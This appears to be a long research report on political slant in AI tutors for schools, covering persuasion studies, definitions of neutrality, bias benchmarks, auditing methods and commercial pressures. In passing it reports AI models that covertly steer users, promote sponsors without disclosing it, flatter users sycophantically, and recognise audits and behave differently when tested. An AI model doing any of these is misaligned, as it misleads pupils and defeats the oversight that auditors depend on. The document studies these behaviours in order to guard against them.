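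The difference in trust is small. Kim and colleagues report that the differences in how human, likeable and emotionally close the chatbot seemed held up in further checks, but they do not report this for trust. The children also read somebody else's conversation, about a problem unrelated to politics. For trust, the researchers analysed only the children's ratings, so the experiment does not show whether children trust chatbots more than their parents do.

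The study by Kim and colleagues gives some support to England's product standards, which discourage AI tutors from using phrases such as "I think". It also cites earlier research in which reminders that users were dealing with a machine reduced trust, even among young children. Any effect on political persuasion is a guess, though. A pupil who likes her tutor may believe more of what it says about a strike, or she may feel freer to argue with it.

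### How much pupils actually use AI tutors

A slanted tutor can only influence pupils who use it, and two trials suggest that whether they do depends heavily on the teacher. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools seldom used an AI tutor provided alongside the learning website Khan Academy. Their gains were small and similar to those of pupils who had Khan Academy alone. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 SD.

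The trials used different products in very different countries, so the teacher's involvement may not account for all of the difference. But the Tennessee result weakens the assumption that pupils are a captive audience. If a school only makes a tutor available, the tutor may reach pupils about as rarely as the assistant's arguments for basic income reached people. If a teacher builds lessons around the tutor, the whole class will hear its account of the strike, but the teacher might notice what the account leaves out.

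Both trials and El Salvador's pilot tested learning, not politics. No published study seems to have given pupils a politically slanted AI tutor for a term or longer and then measured their civic attitudes, although a small or very recent one could easily have been missed. Claims that such a tutor would shape a generation's views, or that it would have little effect on pupils, therefore rely on evidence from textbooks and from experiments with adults.

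### Whether warnings help

Schools could teach pupils to be wary of AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a very simple version of this in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot that would argue against their political opinions, some participants read a short warning that AI models can sound confident while being wrong, that people can instruct them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

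The warning cut the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. In one experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue for gave no detectable extra protection. The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. This matters for schools because a pupil who distrusted everything an AI said would also reject its correct explanations.

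A reduction of half is impressive for a few sentences of text. But Orchinik and Rand tested adults, measured their opinions straight after one conversation, and used chatbots that were openly arguing. Pupils who saw the same warning at the start of every lesson might soon stop reading it. The warning would also help less with the strike lesson, because a pupil who knows that a tutor may be selective still doesn't know that the employer offered arbitration. She would need the habit of asking what the other side said, and a teacher or another source to check the answer against.

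The form of a classroom debate with a chatbot may matter too. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) describes an online experiment in which some people argued for their own side against an AI system, and others had to argue for the side they disagreed with. Those who defended their own side ended up with less polarised views than those who switched, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Teachers often ask pupils to argue against their own beliefs, but according to the paper, what works in a classroom may not work with a chatbot.

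## Can political slant be measured and kept out?

Few pupils will check an AI tutor's account of a strike against another source, so someone else would have to. Everyone who wants a say over the values in AI systems needs a way to tell a slanted answer from a neutral one. Developers invite outsiders to test their models against published rules, governments write neutrality into contracts, parents want to compare products, and a regulator would have to prove that a tutor had broken a duty of balance. But these groups don't all mean the same thing by "neutral".

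### Three meanings of neutrality

Suppose a pupil asks whether a tax cut pays for itself by speeding up growth enough that the government loses no revenue. In 2017 the US Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, claimed that the tax cut then before Congress would do so. Congress's nonpartisan Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the cut would cost about $1.46 trillion over ten years before counting any effect on growth, and that faster growth would recover about $0.4 trillion, a little over a quarter of the cost.

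An AI tutor could be neutral by treating both sides alike. It would present the case for a tax cut as carefully as the case against it. It would also check the claim that a new spending programme will pay for itself, which is more common on the left, as strictly as the claim that a tax cut will.

An AI tutor could instead take a position midway between the two sides. If one party says that growth will recover the whole cost of a tax cut and the other says it will recover nothing, the midpoint is half. But if the first party then claimed that the cut would bring in twice its cost, the midpoint would rise to the whole cost without any new evidence, so this kind of neutrality rewards exaggeration. The midpoint also depends on the country, since a tutor halfway between the two American parties on health care would be to the right of most British politicians.

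A tutor that followed the evidence would say that growth probably recovers part of the tax cut's cost, perhaps a quarter in this case, and that cutting very high tax rates might recover more. Supporters of the tax cut might call that answer biased.

A tutor that follows the evidence can hold both sides to the same standards, but it can't make their cases look equally strong when the evidence for one is much better. People who agree on the figures can still disagree about whether the tax cut was worth its cost. A school would probably do best to follow the evidence on the figures and treat the sides alike on the values, which is roughly the approach in England's guidance for teachers.

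Officials often demand neutrality without explaining how to define or measure bias. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall notes that the Trump administration gave no such guidance when it pushed for AI free from ideological bias.

### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, give several reasons why no AI system can be completely neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. The moderate view is also a political position, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can confirm that a decision was neutral, because nobody can be sure of the decision-maker's intentions or foresee all the consequences. Models also learn from slanted text and from raters with opinions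 of their own. And since a model's answers vary, it can be neutral on average and still give a slanted answer to a particular pupil.

The argument about the midpoint is convincing, but it only rules out neutrality defined as a midpoint. A tutor can apply the same standards to two sides without locating the centre between them. The mistake in the argument about silence is to equate fair treatment with equal results. If a tutor presents both cases well and most of the class then sides with the strikers, the tutor has not necessarily favoured them.

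Fisher and colleagues also seem too pessimistic about checking. Researchers cannot read a developer's mind, but they can collect thousands of a model's answers and run experiments on their effects. When the answers vary, researchers need a larger sample. Fisher and colleagues' argument still supports a narrower claim, that someone has to choose which sides count and which values to take for granted. They partly accept this when they concede that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who already share values such as tolerance.

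They propose approximating neutrality in practice and describe eight ways to do so. The table applies these to a pupil's question about whether the strikers were justified.

| Approximation | What would happen | Main drawback for a school |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The tutor declines to answer | The pupil learns nothing, and refusing only one side's questions is itself a slant |
| Avoidance | The tutor gives the strike's date and size instead | The choice of facts can still favour a side |
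| Reasonable pluralism | The tutor presents every reasonable view | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and the answer may be very long |
| Output transparency | The tutor takes a side and labels the answer as one-sided | The answer may influence the pupil anyway |
| Uniform neutrality | Every pupil gets much the same answer | The answer may have the same slant for everyone |
| Reflective neutrality | Each pupil gets an answer that matches her own politics | The tutor confirms what she already thinks |
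| System transparency | The supplier publishes the tutor's known leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Schools can choose among tutors with different slants | Each pupil may only ever use one |

Reasonable pluralism closely resembles what Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism. Uniform neutrality would make a tutor much easier to check. Matching each pupil's politics is hard to defend in a school because it amounts to sycophancy.

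Fisher and colleagues also tested their scheme on four models that are now old. On political opinion questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while the Chinese model R1 took a side in about a fifth of its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of views 68.8% of the time when asked about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the researchers thought a model should simply endorse. A tutor that did this would look very balanced but would fail to teach the basic civic norms that most democracies want schools to teach.

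### Political questionnaires

The easiest way to measure a model's politics is to give it a questionnaire written for people. Researchers often use the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. The answers place the model on two scales, one from left to right on economics and one from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. These studies have often found that models lean left.

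Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues made the best-known criticism of the method in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They found that most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the test's answers, and that models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced. The answers also changed with how the researchers forced a choice, how they worded the statements, and whether the models could reply at length. The models they tested are long out of date, but the objection is to the method, since pupils don't ask a tutor to rate its agreement with a statement.

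*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent way to compare many models, but acknowledges that fixed answers miss a good deal. It cites work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on different questionnaires. This is a fair case for using questionnaires as an easy way to spot changes in a model. If a model's score jumps after an update, something has probably changed, but the score is little guide to what the model tells pupils.

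A single left-right score can also hide differences on particular issues. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave models several tests and found that closed commercial models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models anyone can download. When asked to classify news articles, the models often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. These errors matter because many newer tests use one AI model to grade another.

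### Placing models among politicians and voters

Political scientists can measure political slant without defining neutrality. They place legislators on a scale according to who votes with whom, so two senators who agree on nearly every bill end up close together. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 43 models. The models voted on 1,221 bills that had come before Congress, decided past Supreme Court cases, and answered 46 questions from large surveys of American voters.

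The models differed widely, and many that looked moderate overall gave strongly slanted answers on individual topics that cancelled out in the average. Suppose a model is two points to the left of centre on abortion and two points to the right on policing. Its average is zero, but a pupil who asks only about policing gets a right-wing answer. A regulator should therefore want results for each topic as well as an overall score.

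The method is artificial in some ways. The researchers told the models to pretend to be voters, judges or members of Congress, although the conclusions broadly held without the role-play. Bills and court cases are also unlike the questions that pupils ask.

A model's expressed politics may not influence anybody, either. In a further experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss a policy with a model. Models instructed to argue for one side moved opinions over ten percentage points further than uninstructed models. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out any effect large enough to matter by the threshold they had set beforehand. This is some reassurance about default slant, though Shu and colleagues did find a small effect when people read a model's account of a strike. People may be easier to influence when reading about an unfamiliar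 event than when discussing a familiar policy.

### Paired prompts

Another method is to ask a model for the same thing from opposite political sides and compare the results. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, including requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers mainly on even-handedness, which covers whether both answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also graded whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused to help.

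Here is how such a test could work for the strike, with invented scores out of ten.

| Request | Depth | Engagement | Evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay arguing that the strikers were right | 9 | 9 | 8 | 26 |
| Write an essay arguing that the employer was right | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |

Suppose the testers call a pair uneven if the totals differ by more than three points. This pair differs by seven, so it fails. If 90 out of 100 pairs pass, the model's score is 90%.

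That score doesn't show which side the model favours. If five of the ten failures favour the left and five favour the right, the model is probably inconsistent. If all ten favour the left, it almost certainly has a slant, because ten random failures would all favour the same side only about once in 500 tests (2 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.002). A company that publishes an even-handedness score should also publish how many failures favoured each side.

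In Anthropic's November 2025 results for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. The comparison was also not quite equal, because Anthropic ran its own models, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic says that system prompts can appreciably change the results.

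The judge was itself a Claude model, which could raise doubts about its grades, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the pairs too. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two AI graders can agree because they make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

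Paired prompts measure whether a model treats both sides alike, so they can penalise it for following the evidence. Suppose the testers ask for one essay arguing that the 2017 tax cut paid for itself and another that it didn't. An honest model will give stronger evidence in the second, and the grader may mark it down for that. The test also misses slant in answers to people who haven't asked for a side. A tutor could write excellent essays for both the strikers and the employer on request, but leave out an arbitration offer when a pupil asks what happened in the strike. Anthropic's version also covers mainly American politics and tests only one reply at a time, whereas a lesson may last forty replies.

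### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI looks for particular faults in a model's answers instead of comparing pairs. Its test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic that run from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores being better, and looks for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view
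- echoing and amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when the user did not ask for that
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The strike lesson clearly covers one side more than the other, so this test is closer to what a school needs. But the grader can only penalise an omission it detects. If GPT-5 has no information about the employer's offer of arbitration, the lesson may get a good score.

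In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The worst average bias scores were 0.138 for the older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions made the models less objective than angry conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased. OpenAI's own model graded the responses, using OpenAI's own definition of bias. The test also left out answers that rely on web search, a serious gap for schools because many AI tutors look things up before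 they answer.

### Asking users from both parties

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall asked 24 models 30 political questions and had Americans judge the slant of the answers, which were shown side by side without the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments, and that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased towards Democratic views. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to Stanford's business school, where Hall works, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

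The most persuasive finding is that people in both parties saw a slant to the left. If Republicans alone had seen it, their own politics might have explained why. The study is also independent of the AI companies. Anthropic's later test likewise put Google's model ahead of OpenAI's, although it used different versions of the models.

But people can only report the slant they notice. Someone who has never heard of the arbitration offer will not notice that it was left out, and a skilful one-sided account may seem fairer than a clumsy balanced one. An accurate answer could also look partisan on a question like the tax cut's cost. The researchers mostly avoided that problem by choosing questions about values, but a school would have to test factual lessons as well.

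### Comparing an answer with its sources

Most of these methods would miss the omitted arbitration offer unless the tester already knew about it. A more direct method is to give the AI system a text and see what it changes. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from American news outlets, using the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet.

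On average, the summaries were less slanted than the articles, but only about 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a more neutral summary. Nearly 95% of neutral articles got neutral summaries. The browsers toned down 41.2% of articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to Republicans, while they treated praise and criticism of Democrats about equally. Xia and colleagues suggest that this difference may reflect how journalists express praise and hostility, so it isn't clear evidence of a slant in the browsers.

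A regulator could copy this method by giving an AI tutor a pack of documents on the strike, including the employer's letters, and counting how often the arbitration offer appears in the lesson. This would catch the omission that a fact-checker misses, but not a supplier that left the letters out of the tutor's library.

### How much slant companies can remove

Developers can reduce slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem noticeably less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans, and increased users' satisfaction. Anthropic puts similar instructions in Claude's system prompt and uses post-training to reward traits such as discussing politics without seeming liberal or conservative.

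That trait is good for a question about values, but on the tax cut it could do harm, because a model that avoided sounding liberal might replace a well-supported answer with a vague one. Polarization Research Lab measured how slanted the answers seemed, so its results cannot show whether the neutral instruction made the answers less accurate. Anyone who tries to remove slant should test accuracy as well as balance.

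The published results are also ageing. The companies have since replaced all six models in Anthropic's comparison, so its scores don't apply to Claude Fable 5.2 or its current rivals. Anthropic now covers political even-handedness and election integrity in its system cards, the long test reports it publishes with new models. These help readers follow one company's models over time, but comparing companies requires the same questions, grader and settings for every model, and preferably a tester who isn't a competitor.

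### Testing a tutor before and after each update

An outside auditor can detect changes in a tutor without defining neutrality, by asking it the same questions before and after each update and comparing the answers. The yearly public tests proposed in The American Mind would be too infrequent for this, since a company can change a system prompt overnight. For the same reason, Aldahoul and colleagues recorded the exact version of each model and the date they tested it.

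The auditor has to ask each question many times, because the answers vary. Suppose a tutor mentions the arbitration offer in 80% of 200 answers before an update and in 60% of 200 answers after it. The standard error of the difference is about 4.5 percentage points, so a fall of 20 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 answers each time, the standard error would be about 14 points, and the same fall could easily be due to chance.

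Auditors also need to guard against false alarms. If they compare 500 questions at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about 25 apparent changes even if nothing has changed. A real slant should produce a pattern, such as facts favorable to employers disappearing from many lessons. It would help to publish some questions so that others can repeat the test, and to keep the rest secret so that a company cannot fix only the answers it knows auditors will check.

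This kind of audit can work even if the company hides its instructions. A hidden instruction can influence users only by changing what the system writes, shows or leaves out, so its effects must be visible in the answers if someone looks at enough of them. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the steered group's conversations. At that rate, an auditor would need 87 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention. A single mention would prove little, since ordinary assistants also discuss basic income. The auditor would do better to start many conversations about jobs and automation and compare the answers with an earlier version's.

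### What an audit can miss

Political steering must show up in some users' answers, but an auditor may not see it in their own. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* found that ChatGPT adapts its answers to the politics it infers from a user's instructions and saved memories. Testing this was laborious. The researchers set up new accounts and repeated their political statements up to ten times, but ChatGPT saved none of them. It began to save political views only after they discussed them with it at length. The account with no political history got answers most like those of the account whose custom instructions expressed Democratic views. This was a small study of one old model, but it suggests that an auditor with a blank account gets answers similar to those one kind of user gets.

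The tutor's own settings are a bigger problem for schools. Companies that build on Claude can change its political defaults, and if a short instruction can make a model seem more neutral, another can presumably make it less so. A high score for Claude therefore doesn't show that a tutor built on Claude is balanced. The auditor needs access to the tutor that pupils use, with the same year group, library and teacher's settings, and a school can require this in its contract.

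Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The blogger cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) cites Anthropic's own finding that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

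These audits tested whether models behave safely, often in elaborate scenarios. A pupil's question about a strike looks much less like a test, but a model would easily recognise the Political Compass Test, which has been online for years. A dishonest company could also design its system to detect auditors, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software reduced emissions only when it recognised a laboratory test. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

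A random sample of pupils' real conversations is the equivalent of the road test for an AI tutor. These conversations contain no signs of a test that could change the tutor's behaviour, and they reflect the school's hidden settings and whatever the tutor has inferred about each pupil. England's product standards already expect suppliers to log prompts and responses. The difficulty is privacy, because removing a pupil's name doesn't remove what she has told the tutor about her family's politics or her parents' asylum claim. The school would have to limit who can read the sample, and at least one reader would need to know enough labour history to notice the missing arbitration offer.

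## Do commercial incentives change what the system teaches?

An audit can show that a tutor's answers have changed, but not why. One possible reason is that the company wants to please the advertisers, subscribers or schools that pay it. This could affect what a pupil reads about a strike, even if nobody at the company has a political aim. If the company runs out of money, somebody else may buy the tutor and its records. There is good evidence that commercial incentives can change a chatbot's answers, but hardly any that they push pupils towards a particular party or ideology.

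### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October it was extending them to 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) records that, as of May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI search summaries also carried paid ads, while Anthropic had promised to keep them out of Claude.

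According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, but not on the Edu accounts that schools and universities buy. OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, based on the age on the account and a model that predicts age from behaviour. It accepts no political advertising and keeps ads away from conversations about politics. Each ad is labelled and appears below the answer, and OpenAI says that advertisers cannot influence the answer.

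A pupil who studies the strike through her school's Edu account should therefore see no ads. She might see some at home, because OpenAI's age predictions will sometimes be wrong and it also shows ads to people who have not logged in, though only ads suitable for all ages. Still, an ad for running shoes below a history answer is unlikely to change anyone's civic attitudes. It would be more worrying if sponsors' interests influenced the answer.

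Commercial incentives often change what models teach if the system prompt encourages it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave models maths problems they could easily solve and prompted them to promote study services such as Chegg when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Every model solved the problems, so the pupil needed no other service. But Grok 4.1 Fast also recommended a sponsor in 47% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on ten models that anyone can download, and these promoted a study service 68% of the time on average.

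Wu and colleagues also had the models act as travel agents. When a model brought up a sponsored flight the customer had not asked about, it gave no false details about either flight, but about 65% of the time it did not disclose the sponsorship. The strike lesson is likewise accurate in every sentence but omits something the reader needs. A school could not rely on an AI tutor's test results to reveal such promotion, because *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that serving ads lowered a model's performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

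These experiments show how models respond to a sponsor's instruction, but they don't show that any product on sale contains one. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how people respond by having 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored".

| How readers found a book | Share who chose a sponsored title |
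|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, and so could the small drop after the warning and labels. Keeping ads out of the answer therefore seems to protect people much better than labelling the ads. Promotion has a far larger effect than covert political steering, probably because few people care much which of two unfamiliar novels they get. A pupil who has never heard of the strike may be nearly as easy to steer.

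Advertisers might also influence answers without instructing anyone. The economists Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz found in 2006 that American personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend the mutual funds of companies that advertised with them. They found no such pattern in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*, so a publication can accept advertising without favoring its advertisers. Nobody has done a similar study of chatbots, and OpenAI's rules give advertisers little to gain from influencing political answers. But under those rules a conversation about a strike earns no advertising money, which gives the company a slight reason to keep such conversations short.

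### Training on approval

Sycophancy has a commercial cause as well. Post-training rewards answers that people rate highly, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) cites research in which raters preferred answers that matched their own beliefs, whether or not the answers were accurate. Even a mild preference can have a large effect, because training pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with them, the model may learn to agree nearly always, rather than 60% of the time, unless some other part of the training prevents it.

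OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and users were soon posting examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and congratulating someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users who had tried it and liked it.

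Sycophancy persists. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with different system prompts. On one benchmark, the model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time with no special prompt and 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy first. When a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers to factual questions, the model was right 59.6% of the time with no special prompt and 81.9% of the time with the accuracy-first prompt.

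They then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one version of the model. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But versions told to flatter did no better than the ordinary model. A company that chose its model by customer satisfaction would have a reason not to make it less sycophantic, but no reason to make it more so.

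This is awkward for schools, which often judge software by asking teachers and pupils whether they like it. A tutor that corrects a pupil's account of the strike may get worse reviews than one that praises it. Friendliness can also make errors harder to catch. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot that was wrong half the time and let them check its answers elsewhere. People with a warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than people with a neutral one.

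### Why flattery does not convert anyone

A sycophantic tutor has no fixed position to promote, so it affects a class differently from a slanted one. An example with invented figures can show how each kind of tutor might affect two pupils who rate their support for the strikers from 0 to 100.

| | Pupil who doubts the strikers | Pupil who supports them | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 40 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
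| After a flattering tutor | 35 | 65 | 50 | 30 |
| After a tutor slanted towards the strikers | 45 | 65 | 55 | 20 |

A tutor that flatters two pupils with opposing views pushes them further apart without changing their average view, while a slanted tutor moves both in the same direction. An auditor who looked only at the class average would therefore catch the slant and miss the flattery. Sycophancy would hinder a company that wanted to convert pupils to its own politics, because its tutor would keep giving way to those who disagreed. But the tutor's default slant may matter more with a pupil who has no opinion yet, because the tutor has no view to agree with.

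Flattery could still contribute to indoctrination, which is about how firmly people hold a belief, not where they got it. If a pupil learned from her father that all strikers are thugs, and the tutor calls this view perceptive, she may become less willing to consider the other side. On Taylor's account, the tutor would share responsibility with her father.

The evidence that sycophantic AI shifts political attitudes in ordinary use is weaker than one might expect. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which political conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in that experiment, while models the researchers had made more or less sycophantic than usual sometimes did.

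Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the best evidence against the fear that sycophantic AI pushes people further apart. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and judging public policies. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite.

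The researchers' explanation is that the AI still mentioned facts and objections that people had missed, and that people expect some flattery and allow for it. A tutor like this would narrow the gap between the two pupils in the table above, even though it praised both. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, it narrowed the gap less but still did not widen it.

Pupils may not react in the same way. Opinions converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less, which fits the idea that people learn to discount flattery. A twelve-year-old may not have learned this yet. Most of the tasks were also economic decisions, and a belief about strikes that a pupil shares with her family may be harder to shift. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) argues for benchmarks that measure sycophancy in AI tutors, which would at least show how much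 flattery pupils get.

### Selling to schools

AI companies are competing to get into schools early. *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* (Singer, 2026) describes a deal for Microsoft to provide AI tools and training to over 200,000 students and teachers in the United Arab Emirates, and another that gives 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan a version of ChatGPT. In Florida, Miami-Dade's schools introduced Google's Gemini for more than 100,000 high school students. Some offers are free. OpenAI has pledged ChatGPT to teachers in India's government schools and offered American schoolteachers a free version until June 2027.

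A free licence makes a school dependent on the product, though it does not slant a lesson on strikes. Teachers build lessons around the product and pupils get used to it, so switching is difficult by the time the company starts charging or changes the model. A school that pays nothing is also in a poor position to demand a say over the content.

The companies fund teacher training too. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a large teachers' union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It plans to train 400,000 teachers in five years. Teachers are the most likely to notice that a tutor has left out the employer's offer of arbitration, so it matters whether the courses teach them to look for such omissions. The union runs the academy, which provides some protection, but its trainers may find it easier to show what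 the sponsors' products can do than to discuss how they fail.

Commercial pressure on political content is more likely to come from the customer. In 2020 the *New York Times* compared American history textbooks that the same publishers sold in California and Texas. The California edition of one textbook explained that court rulings had allowed some gun regulation, while the Texas edition left that space blank. The publishers had adapted the books to what each state's officials wanted. An AI company could do the same for each school district by adding a paragraph to the system prompt, and the tutor would then teach the district's values rather than the company's.

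Contracts protect pupils' data better than they protect lesson content. An American school that shares pupils' records with a supplier without asking parents must normally keep direct control over how the supplier uses them. A 2014 California law bars school software suppliers from selling pupils' information or using it to target advertising. OpenAI says that by default it does not train its models on conversations from Edu accounts.

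Schools usually have much less say over updates. Suppliers of online software typically reserve the right to change it, and announcements of national deals tend to give the number of users but not who approves a new version or checks the history answers. A determined customer can get more control, as Estonia did. Singer reports that researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to change its Estonian service for schools so that it responds to pupils with questions instead of direct answers. This changed the teaching method, but a country could presumably bargain over political balance in the same way. Iceland was more cautious and began with a trial in which only teachers use the chatbots.

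### When the company fails

A school's agreement with a supplier may end if the supplier fails. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district introduced a chatbot called Ed for its pupils and their parents. By June AllHere, the start-up that built it, had furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched the chatbot off.

Character.AI, whose users talk with AI characters, is a larger example of what can happen to the data. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* reported in October 2026 that the company had announced its bankruptcy on the 12th, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. It could sell its users' conversations along with its other assets. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of the chats. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform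 at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to a court's approval. It said that the service would keep running and that the buyer would receive users' data, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

The exception for minors is a real protection, but it came at the end of a bankruptcy, after the children had already had their conversations, and in a case that attracted dozens of state officials. Character.AI is not a school tutor, and a small tutoring company might fail with much less attention. Its records could include years of a pupil's questions about religion, politics and her family. A buyer would get the product as well as the records, and could rewrite its instructions while keeping its name and friendly manner.

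California's law lets a supplier's new owner take over pupils' information if the owner continues to follow the law. This keeps the data away from advertisers but gives parents no choice about who the new owner is.

### The case for leaving it to the market

Supporters of commercial AI can argue that competition limits these problems. In the basic income experiment, people who used the covertly steered assistant were slightly less willing to continue with it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the more sycophantic AI as less useful and less enjoyable. They also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic than older ones.

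This fits Naveed and Fain's results better than it first appears. Both experiments suggest that people are content with roughly the amount of flattery they get now, so competition may stop companies from adding more without giving them a reason to remove any. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) mentions a "perverse incentive" in which people seek out the systems that distort their reasoning. The market evidence suggests this incentive exists but is limited.

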